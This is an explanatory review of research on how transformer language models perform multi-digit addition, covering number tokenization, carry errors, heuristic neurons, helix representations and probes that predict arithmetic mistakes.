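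Mistral, Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-3.5 on split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. For closed models, Bie and colleagues relied on the companies' token counters. The token count rises by one for every three digits in Claude Opus 4.1 and by one for every digit in Gemini 2.5.

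### The fourth-digit error

The clearest evidence that the direction of the cut matters comes from long-outdated models. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples. They couldn't change the tokenizer, so they inserted commas to force right-cut groups. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

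Commas could also help because they are familiar, or because extra tokens give the model more steps to compute. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, although people don't normally write numbers like 8#302#080. Separators didn't help, and often reduced accuracy, when the digits were still grouped from the left. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help either. The benefit therefore seems to come from where the number is split.

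In a test that controlled the length of the answer, GPT-3.5 got only 25 of 1,300 problems wrong when the numbers were split into groups starting from the right. When the groups started from the left, it got 56 of the 900 problems wrong where the answer was as long as the longer operand, and 367 of the 400 where the answer was longer than both operands.

Almost all of these wrong answers had the same flaw. The first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. One of the problems of this type in the paper is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

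| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second number | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Sum of the two tokens | 1182 | 1153 | 6 |
| Answer | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The second pair of tokens makes 1153 and carries a 1 into the first pair, which makes 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three of these digits, so the fourth, 3, goes into the second token, followed by the 15 from 1153. The fourth digit moves into the next token like this whenever the answer is one digit longer than the longer operand.

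A model that ignored the spill and added only the second tokens would write 153 instead of 315. It would usually get the fifth and sixth digits wrong too, but GPT-3.5 got those wrong only some of the time. GPT-3.5 seems to have moved the later digits to their new places fairly well and failed mainly on the digit that came from the other pair of tokens. Missed carries don't explain all of these errors, because the wrong digits were off by one only slightly more often than by other amounts.

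The difficult step was writing an answer whose digits were grouped differently from those of both operands. Different place values in the operands' tokens did much less harm. GPT-3.5 got about 94% of sums right across the nine length combinations where the answer was no longer than the longer operand. In six of those combinations, the operands had different lengths, so their groups, cut from the left, didn't line up. By this measure, 1234567 + 89123 is one of the easier sums, because its answer is the same length as its longer operand.

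Singh and Strouse see such a regular error as a sign that the model follows a systematic procedure rather than loosely matching similar sums in its training data. GPT-3.5 could also largely correct the error when the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with the digits grouped from the right before answering. It then did nearly as well as when it received the problem in that form. It improved less when it wrote only the answer that way.

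The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. It was much less pronounced in GPT-4's June version, but more pronounced again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming unhelpful token splits and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI hadn't published their sizes.

### Why the number of carries doesn't predict errors

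Singh and Strouse found no tendency for GPT-3.5 to make more mistakes in sums with more carries. This held for both cuts, once they left out the left-cut problems with longer answers. The finding doesn't contradict the lookahead and noise accounts, because they predict errors where it is hard to tell whether a column carries and don't treat carries as difficult in themselves.

In 7777777 + 5555555, the digits in each column add to 12, so every column produces a carry whether or not it receives one. In 4444444 + 5555555, the digits in each column add to 9, so nothing carries, but a single incoming carry would make a column produce one too. A model that took the units sum to be 10 would therefore carry through every column and get every digit wrong.

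In random sums, doubtful columns are about equally common among those that carry and those that don't. About half of all columns carry. A total of 10 occurs in 9.5% of columns and a total of 9 in another 9.5%, so

P(close | carry) = 0.095 / 0.5 = 19%

P(close | no carry) = 0.095 / 0.5 = 19%

The same is true of raw sums of 9, which make up 10% of each group. Accuracy would therefore hardly depend on the number of carries, even if every mistake came from a doubtful carry. A better test would group the addition problems by how many close carries or raw sums of 9 they contain.

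The other errors in Singh and Strouse's experiments look very much like carrying mistakes. With right-cut groups, 24 of the 25 wrong answers contained a digit that was off by one, and in all 24 it was the last digit of a token. With left-cut groups, the same was true of 51 of the 56 wrong answers to problems whose answer was no longer than the numbers being added. The last digit of a token is where the carry from the next token arrives. The model produces all three digits within a token at once, and it rarely got the carries between them wrong.

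The number of these errors also gives a rough idea of how far ahead the model looked. Each answer in right-cut groups has two places where a carry crosses from one token to another. A model that looked one column beyond each place and guessed the undecided carries would get each of those two carries wrong 5% of the time, giving about 127 wrong answers in 1,300. If it looked two columns beyond, it would give about 13. GPT-3.5 made 24 errors, which is much closer to 13 than to 127. So a model from early 2023 already seems to have used more than the next column, at least with helpful cuts and eight examples.

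### Shifts of three digits

Bie and colleagues found signs of three-digit tokens in much longer sums. GPT-5 was more accurate at lengths divisible by three. The share of misaligned answers also rose and fell with a clear period of three in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the models with three-digit tokens, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models.

The fourth-digit error can't explain this pattern, because that error depends on the answer being longer than the operands. This is true of about 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers, whether or not their length is a multiple of three. The operands' tokens don't explain the pattern by themselves either, because both numbers in these tests had the same length, so their groups of digits, cut from the left, always lined up.

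Bie and colleagues point to the last token, which has only one or two digits when a number's length isn't a multiple of three. A model that treats it as a full token will misjudge the place value of every digit before it. Models may also be less familiar with how these numbers are split. When the length is a multiple of three, the tokens match the groups in numbers written with commas, so each represents a number of ones, thousands, millions and so on. At other lengths, the full tokens represent multiples of ten or a hundred times those values, which a model will see less often in ordinary text.

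The usual shifts also match the length of one token, which is three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit in the Gemini and Gemma models. This suggests that the shifts occur in whole tokens and that the same mechanism may cause both kinds.

Longer tokens may also make alignment easier because there are fewer of them. Two 100-digit numbers contain 200 single-digit tokens but only 68 tokens of up to three digits. In the earlier example, where an attention head's score for the right token is 5 higher than for each of the others, this would raise the weight on that token from 43% to 69%. Bie and colleagues found more misalignment overall in the models with single-digit tokens. They suggest that three-digit tokens reduce misalignment but that the short tokens at the end cancel part of the benefit.

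This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than their tokenizers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 made similar comparisons between models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference in tokenization.

### A carry from the next token

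When Llama-3 adds six-digit numbers, each operand and the answer are split into two tokens. The first answer token depends on whether adding the operands' second tokens produces a carry. Baeumel and colleagues used this to test whether Llama-3 looks ahead by digits or by tokens. They made three sets of 100 sums, DS6 to DS8, which differ in where the carry into column 3 (the last digit of the first token) begins.

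| Set | Carry into column 3 | Example | Raw sum of column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS6 | None | 111234 + 111514 = 222748 | 7 |
| DS7 | Starts in column 2 | 111721 + 111435 = 223156 | 11 |
| DS8 | Starts in column 1 and passes through column 2 | 111382 + 111634 = 223016 | 9 |

Llama-3's accuracy on the digit in column 3 dropped sharply in DS8, as the one-column rule predicts. If the model uses only one digit beyond the first token, the example gives it 3 + 6 = 9, which doesn't determine whether there is a carry. If it instead added the second tokens exactly before writing the first, it would get 382 + 634 = 1016, which is more than 999 and so produces a carry, and DS8 would be no harder than DS7.

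Llama-3 has less of this difficulty when the whole sum fits into one token. Llama-3-8B correctly answers 99.2% of sums of two three-digit numbers, well above the roughly 95% it could have reached by guessing every carry that depended on the units. The model can therefore resolve most cascades within a token in a single pass, but it often fails when a similar cascade begins in the next token.

The training penalty may be one reason. When the model writes 402 as one token, the penalty covers all three digits. When it writes the 223 of 223016, it needs the carry from 382 + 634, but adding the tens digits lowers the penalty only in the few sums where they decide the carry.

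DS8 shows that writing three digits at once doesn't make the model look ahead three digits at a time. This result fits the evidence that models represent the separate digits inside a token, but it doesn't prove that Llama-3 adds column by column. A model that added the two tokens as approximate quantities would have the same difficulty, because the second tokens in DS8 always add up to between 1,000 and 1,098, close to the point where the carry begins. In DS7, their sum can be as high as 1,998, so the carry is usually much clearer.

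Comparing the DS8 example with 111512 + 111503 = 223015 would distinguish these explanations. The second tokens add up to 1,015, almost the same as in the DS8 example, but here the hundreds digits add up to 10, so they produce a carry whatever the lower digits are. This sum should be easy for a model that looks one digit ahead, but as hard as the DS8 example for one that compares approximate quantities. DS7 may already contain enough such sums for a first test.

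The three sets also lack a counterpart to DS5, in which a column adds up to 9 but nothing carries. A model that never carried when unsure would get a sum like 111342 + 111634 = 222976 right but fail on all of DS8. Without such sums, we can't tell from the drop whether Llama-3 was guessing, was biased against carrying, or had a weak signal from the tens.

### Changing only the tokens

The fourth-digit error almost certainly comes from how the numbers were cut into tokens, because it disappeared when the same model was given the same numbers in right-cut groups. Mistakes at close carries don't depend on any particular cut, since Gemma makes them with single-digit tokens and GPT-3.5 still made some apparent ones with right-cut groups. For these mistakes, the tokens mainly determine which digits are at risk. Misalignment also occurs with both single-digit and three-digit tokens, but the tokens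 seem to determine the usual size of the shift.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy changes when digits are grouped into tokens differently, without changing the model's weights. The test used 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The model's tokenizer normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. The researchers passed these tokens to the model directly, so they didn't need commas to force the new grouping. Grouping from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, although the model had never seen numbers without commas split this way in training.

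The model therefore failed at least a third of the problems with the usual split even though it could solve them with a different one. Its weights already contained a procedure for adding long numbers, but the usual split kept it from applying that procedure reliably. The remaining 29.8% of errors show that the split wasn't the only obstacle. Zheng and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for addition and subtraction combined and don't classify the errors, so it isn't clear whether errors in the fourth digit, alignment or carrying decreased most.

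The result also complicates the explanation of the fourth-digit error. Zheng and colleagues found that models generally return to their usual tokens when they reply, however the prompt is split. If Llama did so here, the token boundaries in its operands and answers often didn't line up, yet it still did much better. Right-cut groups may help mostly by making the operands easier to read. In Singh and Strouse's tests, GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it gave left-cut answers to right-cut problems, but those answers had separators in unusual places, which may have caused part of the loss.

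Training models from scratch lets researchers vary how the operands and the answer are tokenized separately. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* did this with small four-layer transformers that added numbers of up to three digits and wrote the units digit first. Each number was either one token or three single-digit tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each kind of model.

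| Operands | Answer | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token | One token | 85.3% |

The paper concludes that how well a model learns depends on how the answer is split into tokens. Models that wrote the answer as single digits learned quickly and reliably, whatever the form of the operands, while those that wrote it as one token often failed to learn the task well. A one-token answer gives the model a single right-or-wrong signal for a choice among 1,000 numbers, whereas writing three single digits gives it three signals, each for a choice among ten.

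But among the best versions, the two mixed kinds did almost equally well, and only the models with whole numbers on both sides were clearly worse. In the models that wrote the leading digit first, the operands' tokens also affected how much the models worked out in advance. Just before that digit, probes could read the second digit 69% of the time in models that received whole numbers, but only 29% of the time in models that received single digits, although both kinds wrote single digits.

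*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* also trained small models on the same number tasks with different tokens. Models consistently did better with single-digit tokens than with groups of up to three digits, though single digits made the texts longer. Neither study settles what happens in long additions, where it matters whether digits are grouped from the left or the right. In the first study, every number fits into one token, so there are no groups to line up.

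Singh and Strouse called for a larger experiment that trains one language model several times on the same data and changes only how it splits numbers into tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *TokSuite*, training 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differ only in their tokenizers, which include both single-digit and three-digit schemes. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so those with longer tokens saw more text. The model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer saw about 471 gigabytes, compared with 100 for the one with a byte-by-byte tokenizer.

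The mathematics part of their benchmark starts from only 20 elementary questions, chosen because most of the models could answer them, so it can't show how the models fail on long sums. The models are public, so researchers could test them on Bie and colleagues' additions and the DS6 to DS8 sets. This would show which errors change with the tokenizer when the architecture and the sources of training text stay the same. It wouldn't completely isolate the effect of how the tokenizers split numbers, because they also split words differently.

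## Exact algorithm or combined heuristics

Since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does much better on ten-digit problems when their digits are grouped from the right, its weights must contain a way to add long numbers that works at least some of the time. This could be an algorithm, or a large collection of rules of thumb that works on most sums.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The missing-procedure claim is that the model's weights contain no procedure that works in the general case. A model without one can still get most sums right, as a model with one column of lookahead does.

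The summed-rules claim is that the weights contain many partial rules. Each rule raises the logits of all answers with some property, such as being even or lying between 150 and 180. The right answer usually has more of these properties than any other number, so it gets the highest logit.

The noisy-execution claim is that the weights contain a procedure that would add any two numbers correctly if every step were exact, but that some steps go wrong.

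Missing procedure and noisy execution are mutually exclusive explanations, because a model either has a general procedure or lacks one. Both are compatible with a model that sums the outputs of several rules, since those rules may cover every case or leave gaps.

| Claim | Long cascades | New lengths | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing procedure | Failure beyond a fixed number of columns | Sharp drop beyond familiar lengths | No fixed pattern |
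| Summed rules | Failure where few rules separate the likeliest answers | Depends on whether the rules apply to digits or to whole numbers | Share properties with the right answer, such as its last digit |
| Noisy execution | Slightly more failures with each extra column | Gradual decline | Differ by one faulty step, such as one missed carry |

A model that can follow a carry through three columns and guesses beyond that would get every three-column cascade right and half of the four-column ones wrong. A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong would fail on about 3% of three-column cascades, 4% of four-column ones and 10% of ten-column ones. These error patterns are harder to tell apart if the noise affects a single estimate of the whole carry, as *The Shape of Addition* proposes, because a long cascade then puts that estimate right at the threshold.

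"Noise" again means the influence of details that shouldn't matter, so the noisy-execution explanation also predicts that presenting the same problem differently can correct a wrong answer.

### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

The most detailed evidence for summed rules comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They studied the four basic operations with operands up to 300, mainly in Llama-3-8B. To find the circuit, they applied Stolfo and colleagues' swapping method to 100 correctly answered problems per operation. The circuit needed six attention heads for addition and 20 for multiplication.

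They then repeated the swaps on single neurons in the later MLPs. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ_n h_n v_n

Here h_n is the activation of neuron n, and v_n is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The model scores token k by comparing the final residual stream with a vector u_k. Apart from a final rescaling, the neurons therefore add

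z_k = Σ_n h_n (v_n · u_k)

to the logit of token k. A neuron can raise many answers slightly, and the answer that gains most in total wins.

In each of layers 16 to 31, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. But the measure of performance is lenient. It divides the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescales the ratio. If the correct answer has a logit of 19.2 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio before rescaling is 0.96, even though the model answers wrongly.

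By plotting when these neurons fire, Nikankin and colleagues identified five kinds of heuristic.

| Kind | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result between 240 and 270 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | an operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | the digits match a template | result has 5 as its tens digit |
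| Identical operands | both operands are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons promote the result directly. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 fires for sums between about 240 and 270, and its vector most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259. Other neurons respond to a single operand. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 fires for operands below about 100, and its vector promotes numbers with no obvious connection to the result. Neurons like this probably supply information to later layers.

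The researchers classified the neurons automatically by measuring the overlap between the problems that satisfy a given rule and an equal number of problems that activate the neuron most. An overlap of 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. This threshold is strict for narrow rules but not for broad ones. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to this rule would still overlap with it by about 50%.

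### Three rules and one sum

A toy example shows how such rules can add 147 and 255. Suppose that three neurons fire:

- a range neuron adds 2 to the logits of all numbers from 390 to 420, because the operands are close to 150 and 250
- a last-digit neuron adds 2 to all numbers ending in 2, because the operands end in 7 and 5
- a divisibility neuron adds 1 to all multiples of 3, because both operands are multiples of 3

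| Answer | Range | Last digit | Divisibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 392 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 412 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 399 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 432 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 302 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Together, the rules select the correct answer, 402, although no single rule identifies it and none computes a carry. Only one number in 30 satisfies both the last-digit rule and the divisibility rule, so these two rules identify the answer within any range of up to 30 consecutive numbers that contains it.

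If the divisibility neuron fired at a fifth of its usual strength, 402 would score only 0.2 higher than 392, and a slight bias toward smaller numbers could reverse the order. The wrong answer, 392, would look exactly like a missed carry from the units column. Another range neuron, for 380 to 430, wouldn't help because it would raise 392, 402 and 412 equally.

### Removing the heuristic neurons

If models rely on these rules, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm the problems that satisfy it. Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested 100 problems that satisfied its rule and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had solved. On average, accuracy on the matching problems fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%, and for most heuristics it fell more than accuracy on the other problems. It didn't fall further because other heuristics still support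 the same answers, and because some neurons fire on only some of the problems that satisfy their rule.

In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues removed, for each problem, the neurons whose rules matched its operands and result. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true of earlier versions of Pythia saved during training, back to the first that could do arithmetic well. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, different mechanism.

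These tests show that the neurons matter, but not that the rules replace a calculation. A neuron can fire for results between 240 and 270 only if the model has already computed an approximate result. In Llama-3-8B, probes can recover the answer well before layer 31, so neuron 9208 may only help turn a finished result into a token. In that case, removing it would lower accuracy no matter how the model calculated the result.

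### What differs when the model is wrong

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because it had too few rules for them. But together those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer than in the problems it got right. They conclude that the heuristics fail mainly because they promote the correct answer too weakly.

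Because more neurons had a smaller total effect, each one contributed less on average. This is evidence against simple gaps in coverage, and it fits with rules that exist but work imprecisely. The number of neurons is a poor guide anyway, because neurons that raise the scores of the correct answer and its closest alternatives equally don't help the model choose between them.

The small difference in logits explains little by itself. These neurons produce much of the answer's logit, so almost any theory predicts a lower total for the correct answer when the model gets a problem wrong. What decides the answer is the margin over the strongest competitor:

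margin = z_correct − max z_wrong

In the toy example, lowering the correct answer's total from 5 to 4.8 wouldn't change the answer, but raising 392's total from 4 to 5.2 would. A slight average difference in z_correct therefore doesn't show whether the model made errors because the correct answer's total was too low or because a competitor's was too high. Averaging over the 50 problems in each group could also hide several kinds of failure.

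Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran a more direct test in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as plain symbols, Python code and word problems. They identified the neurons with the largest effect in each form and kept those that mattered in all three. They then took calculations that a model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as plain symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

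Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the activations of shared neurons, not from separate mechanisms for each form. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model answered correctly, and many of these neurons promote results directly. The test therefore can't show whether the neurons themselves malfunctioned or received bad information from earlier layers.

The models' accuracy in the different forms may say more about whether they lack a procedure. These are the shares of 2,520 multiplications with results below 1,000 that each model solved:

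| Model | Plain symbols | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model solved over three times as many of the products in code as in plain symbols. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must have had a way to calculate those products. This is what noisy execution predicts, although the results cover only multiplication with single-token answers.

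### Separate neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence that the calculation is more organised than a bag of heuristics. The researchers gave models 1,000 additions in which no column carries. They looked for neurons whose activation reliably distinguishes the sums within one column, such as 7 + 1 from 3 + 4 in the units. The neurons they found formed largely separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds.

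They then swapped one group's activations between two problems. For example, replacing the units group's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit, giving 573. The table shows how often the answer changed from the original result to exactly the intended one across 200 pairs of additions.

| Swapped group | Llama-3-8B | OLMo 2 7B | Llama-3-70B |
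|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 44% | 24% |
| Tens | 33% | 54% | 15% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 51.5% | 33.5% |

A random answer would match the intended one far less often, so the groups do influence separate digits. But the separation is incomplete, since each swap in Llama-3-8B moved about 25 to 30 percentage points of probability to answers that didn't combine the two results' digits. The groups are also large. Together they contained, on average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer of Llama-3-8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

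Carries seem to depend on something else. The researchers replaced the units group in 347 + 231 with the one from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12. If the group passed on the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. But the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the swap mostly transferred the digit without its carry. In Baeumel and colleagues' lookahead study, by contrast, swapping the tens group in Gemma-2-9B did transfer a carry to the hundreds digit. The two models may handle carries differently, perhaps because Llama writes all three digits at once and Gemma writes only the hundreds digit at that point.

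*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit groups. A neuron for even results belongs to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is the same as one for a hundreds digit of 9. The researchers found such matches among the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group and layer, but they describe this analysis as preliminary. Nikankin and colleagues also found a neuron for subtraction results divisible by 8, which doesn't fit this account because divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits.

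### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a single algorithm for sums of two numbers below 100. The model rotates one number's position on each circle of the helix by the other number's angle. For 47 + 25, the angles on the circle with period 100 are 169.2° and 90°, which add up to 259.2°, the angle for 72.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found these stages:

- attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of both operands to the last position
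- MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum
- MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the possible answers

At some layers, a fitted helix of the sum with nine parameters could replace the last position's vector more effectively than a general 27-dimensional approximation. The researchers couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the angles. A rotation could use the identity

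cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but they never located the multiplications in the network. Replacing the vector with the sum's helix also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, so that model may use additional methods.

GPT-J still got 19.5% of these sums wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A missed carry would make an answer 10 too low, but only when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such units digits were not significantly more common in the answers that were 10 too low than in the other errors. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but if missed carries were the cause, the difference should have been very large.

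They suspect the step that turns the helix into logits. To see why it might cause errors of 10, suppose that the model scores each candidate k for a sum s by how well it matches the position on each circle:

score(k) = Σ_T cos(2π(k − s)/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For 47 + 25 = 72, this gives

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
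| 62 or 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 52 or 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 71 or 73 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Answers that are off by 10 score closest to the right one, while those that are off by 1 score much lower. 172 would tie with 72, and only the helix's linear term could separate them. GPT-J's real logits have a similar pattern, most often with a dominant period of 10. They also tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

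This is evidence for a sound procedure with imprecise output, but it is equally consistent with a sum of heuristics, because a neuron that responds to a + b with a period of 5 is also a modulo heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the problems they tested, and most of these neurons had periodic responses. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and may have described some of the same neurons, but they regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, since other neurons respond to ranges or digit patterns.

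### From short sums to long ones

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a true algorithm and suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. One could extend this to explain failures on long numbers: models add short numbers by summing rules that don't work for longer ones, and they have no other method.

The claim about short numbers has the best support, but mostly for models that write the whole answer as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. Even for short numbers, accuracy can depend heavily on the size of the operands. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with operands below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests with operands up to 300. The prompts also differed, so operand size may not explain the whole drop.

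The heuristics might still work for longer numbers. When people add long numbers on paper, the algorithm they follow is to apply memorized sums, such as 7 + 5 = 12, column by column and pass on the carry. A model with three-digit tokens could use its heuristics in the same way, adding one pair of tokens at a time. The heuristics would only have to cover sums up to 999 + 999 plus a carry of 1, however long the numbers were.

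A set of periodic rules can even be an exact algorithm without any columns. The remainder of a sum follows directly from the remainders of its operands:

(a + b) mod m = (a mod m + b mod m) mod m

Nikankin and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to a number's remainder after division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15. The smallest number divisible by all of these is 360,360, so the remainders together identify every number below it. A model that computed all of them precisely could add perfectly up to that limit, but beyond it couldn't distinguish answers that are 360,360 apart. No study claims that a language model has such a complete set. Still, the example shows that combined heuristics can be exact within a range and fail abruptly beyond it, so we can't tell which kind of mechanism a model has from perfect short sums or a sudden collapse on longer ones.

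The weakest assumption is that models have nothing else to use. Regrouping the tokens nearly doubled Llama-3.1's accuracy on ten-digit problems, which would be hard to explain if its rules worked only for short numbers. To add numbers this long, a model has to match up the right tokens and carry between them, and the heuristic-neuron studies examined neither step. A follow-up could test whether Llama-3-8B, when it adds 111382 + 111634 = 223016, writes 016 with the same neurons it uses to add 382 and 634 on their own.

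## Signals inside the model that predict its errors

If a model has a correct method for addition but applies it unreliably, its activations might still encode the right digit when it writes a wrong one. Several groups have trained probes to look for that digit and for signs that an answer is about to be wrong.

### Four things a probe can read

Suppose a model is about to answer 302 to 147 + 255 = 402. Just before it writes the 3, a probe could look for any of the following:

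| What the probe reads | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| The digit the model is about to write | 3 |
| The correct digit | 4 |
| Whether these two digits differ | yes |
| How uncertain the model is | perhaps 55% for 3 and 44% for 4 |

The final vector determines the probability of every digit, so it must contain both the digit the model is about to write and the model's uncertainty about it. The correct digit doesn't have to be there, and there might be no trace of it if the model missed the carry completely.

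A probe that finds the correct digit doesn't show that the model has computed the answer. The probe is trained to predict correct answers, so it may combine information that the model never combines. If the model is usually right, a probe can also score well by reading the digit the model is about to write.

### Error detectors for short sums

Sun and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, with pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000. The model got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (1.04%). All but one of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers concentrated on that digit. They selected 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, spread evenly over the hundreds digits 2 to 9. They trained probes on the vector at the equals sign for 70% of these sums and tested the probes on the remaining 240.

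A linear probe, which turned the vector into a single number and rounded it to the nearest digit, failed at every layer. A circular probe projected the vector onto a plane and converted its angle into a digit. In the last layers, it was about 92% accurate at reading the digit the model was about to write, and over 90% accurate at reading the correct digit.

This contrast fits the evidence that models encode digits on circles, because no straight line passes through digits on a circle in order. Linear methods can still extract the digits. Logistic regression, which computes a separate linear score for each digit and picks the highest, worked about as well as the circular probe.

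Sun and colleagues then built two kinds of error detector. One kind compared a probe for the model's output digit with a probe for the correct digit and reported an error when the two disagreed. The other was trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most detectors were over 90% accurate in the later layers, and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 240 test sums, differences of a few percentage points between detectors may be due to chance. The results were similar for Phi-3, for a mixture of additions and subtractions, and for numbers of up to five digits.

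In the researchers' control, layer-5 probes could read the operands but not the result, so the probes probably don't add the numbers from scratch. But a probe at a late layer could still perform the last step of the addition itself, for example by combining the raw sum of the hundreds with a weak carry signal and weighing that signal better than the model does. Another useful control would be to train the same small network on the six operand digits of the same sums. If it couldn't learn to add even from perfect digits, it probably couldn't do so from activations either.

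### The effect of selecting wrong answers

A test set in which half the answers are wrong differs greatly from a set of ordinary sums. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B made most of its mistakes at the hundreds digit when the tens digits added to 9. About 10% of the sums below 1,000 are of this kind. If all the errors in Sun and colleagues' study came from such sums, the model would have got about one in ten such sums wrong.

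In a set of 400 wrong and 400 right answers, however, all the wrong answers would come from sums whose tens digits add up to 9, but only about 37 of the right ones would. A detector that flagged every such sum, without using the model's internal activations, would classify 763 of the 800 answers correctly, or 95%, which is about as good as the best probes. If only 80% of the errors came from these sums, it would still classify 85% of the answers correctly.

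The same selection could make it seem that a probe can read the correct digit from inside the model. When the tens digits add up to 9, two hundreds digits are plausible, and in the selected set the model would have chosen the wrong one in over 90% of these cases. A probe that returned the model's second choice whenever the tens digits added up to 9 would therefore be right 95% of the time on that set. On ordinary sums, it would be right only 91% of the time, compared with 99% for the model itself.

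Nobody has shown that the probes follow this rule. One could rule it out by testing the probes only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, half of which the model answered correctly, but Sun and colleagues report no such test.

The rarity of errors also limits the practical use of a detector. If it correctly classifies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, and 1.04% of answers are wrong, then

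P(wrong | flagged) = (0.0104 × 0.95) / (0.0104 × 0.95 + 0.9896 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

so five out of six alarms would be false.

### Transfer to word problems

Sun and colleagues next looked at additions inside worked solutions. They took school word problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write every step as an equation. Error detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate in the last layers. Detectors trained only on plain sums reached about 85%.

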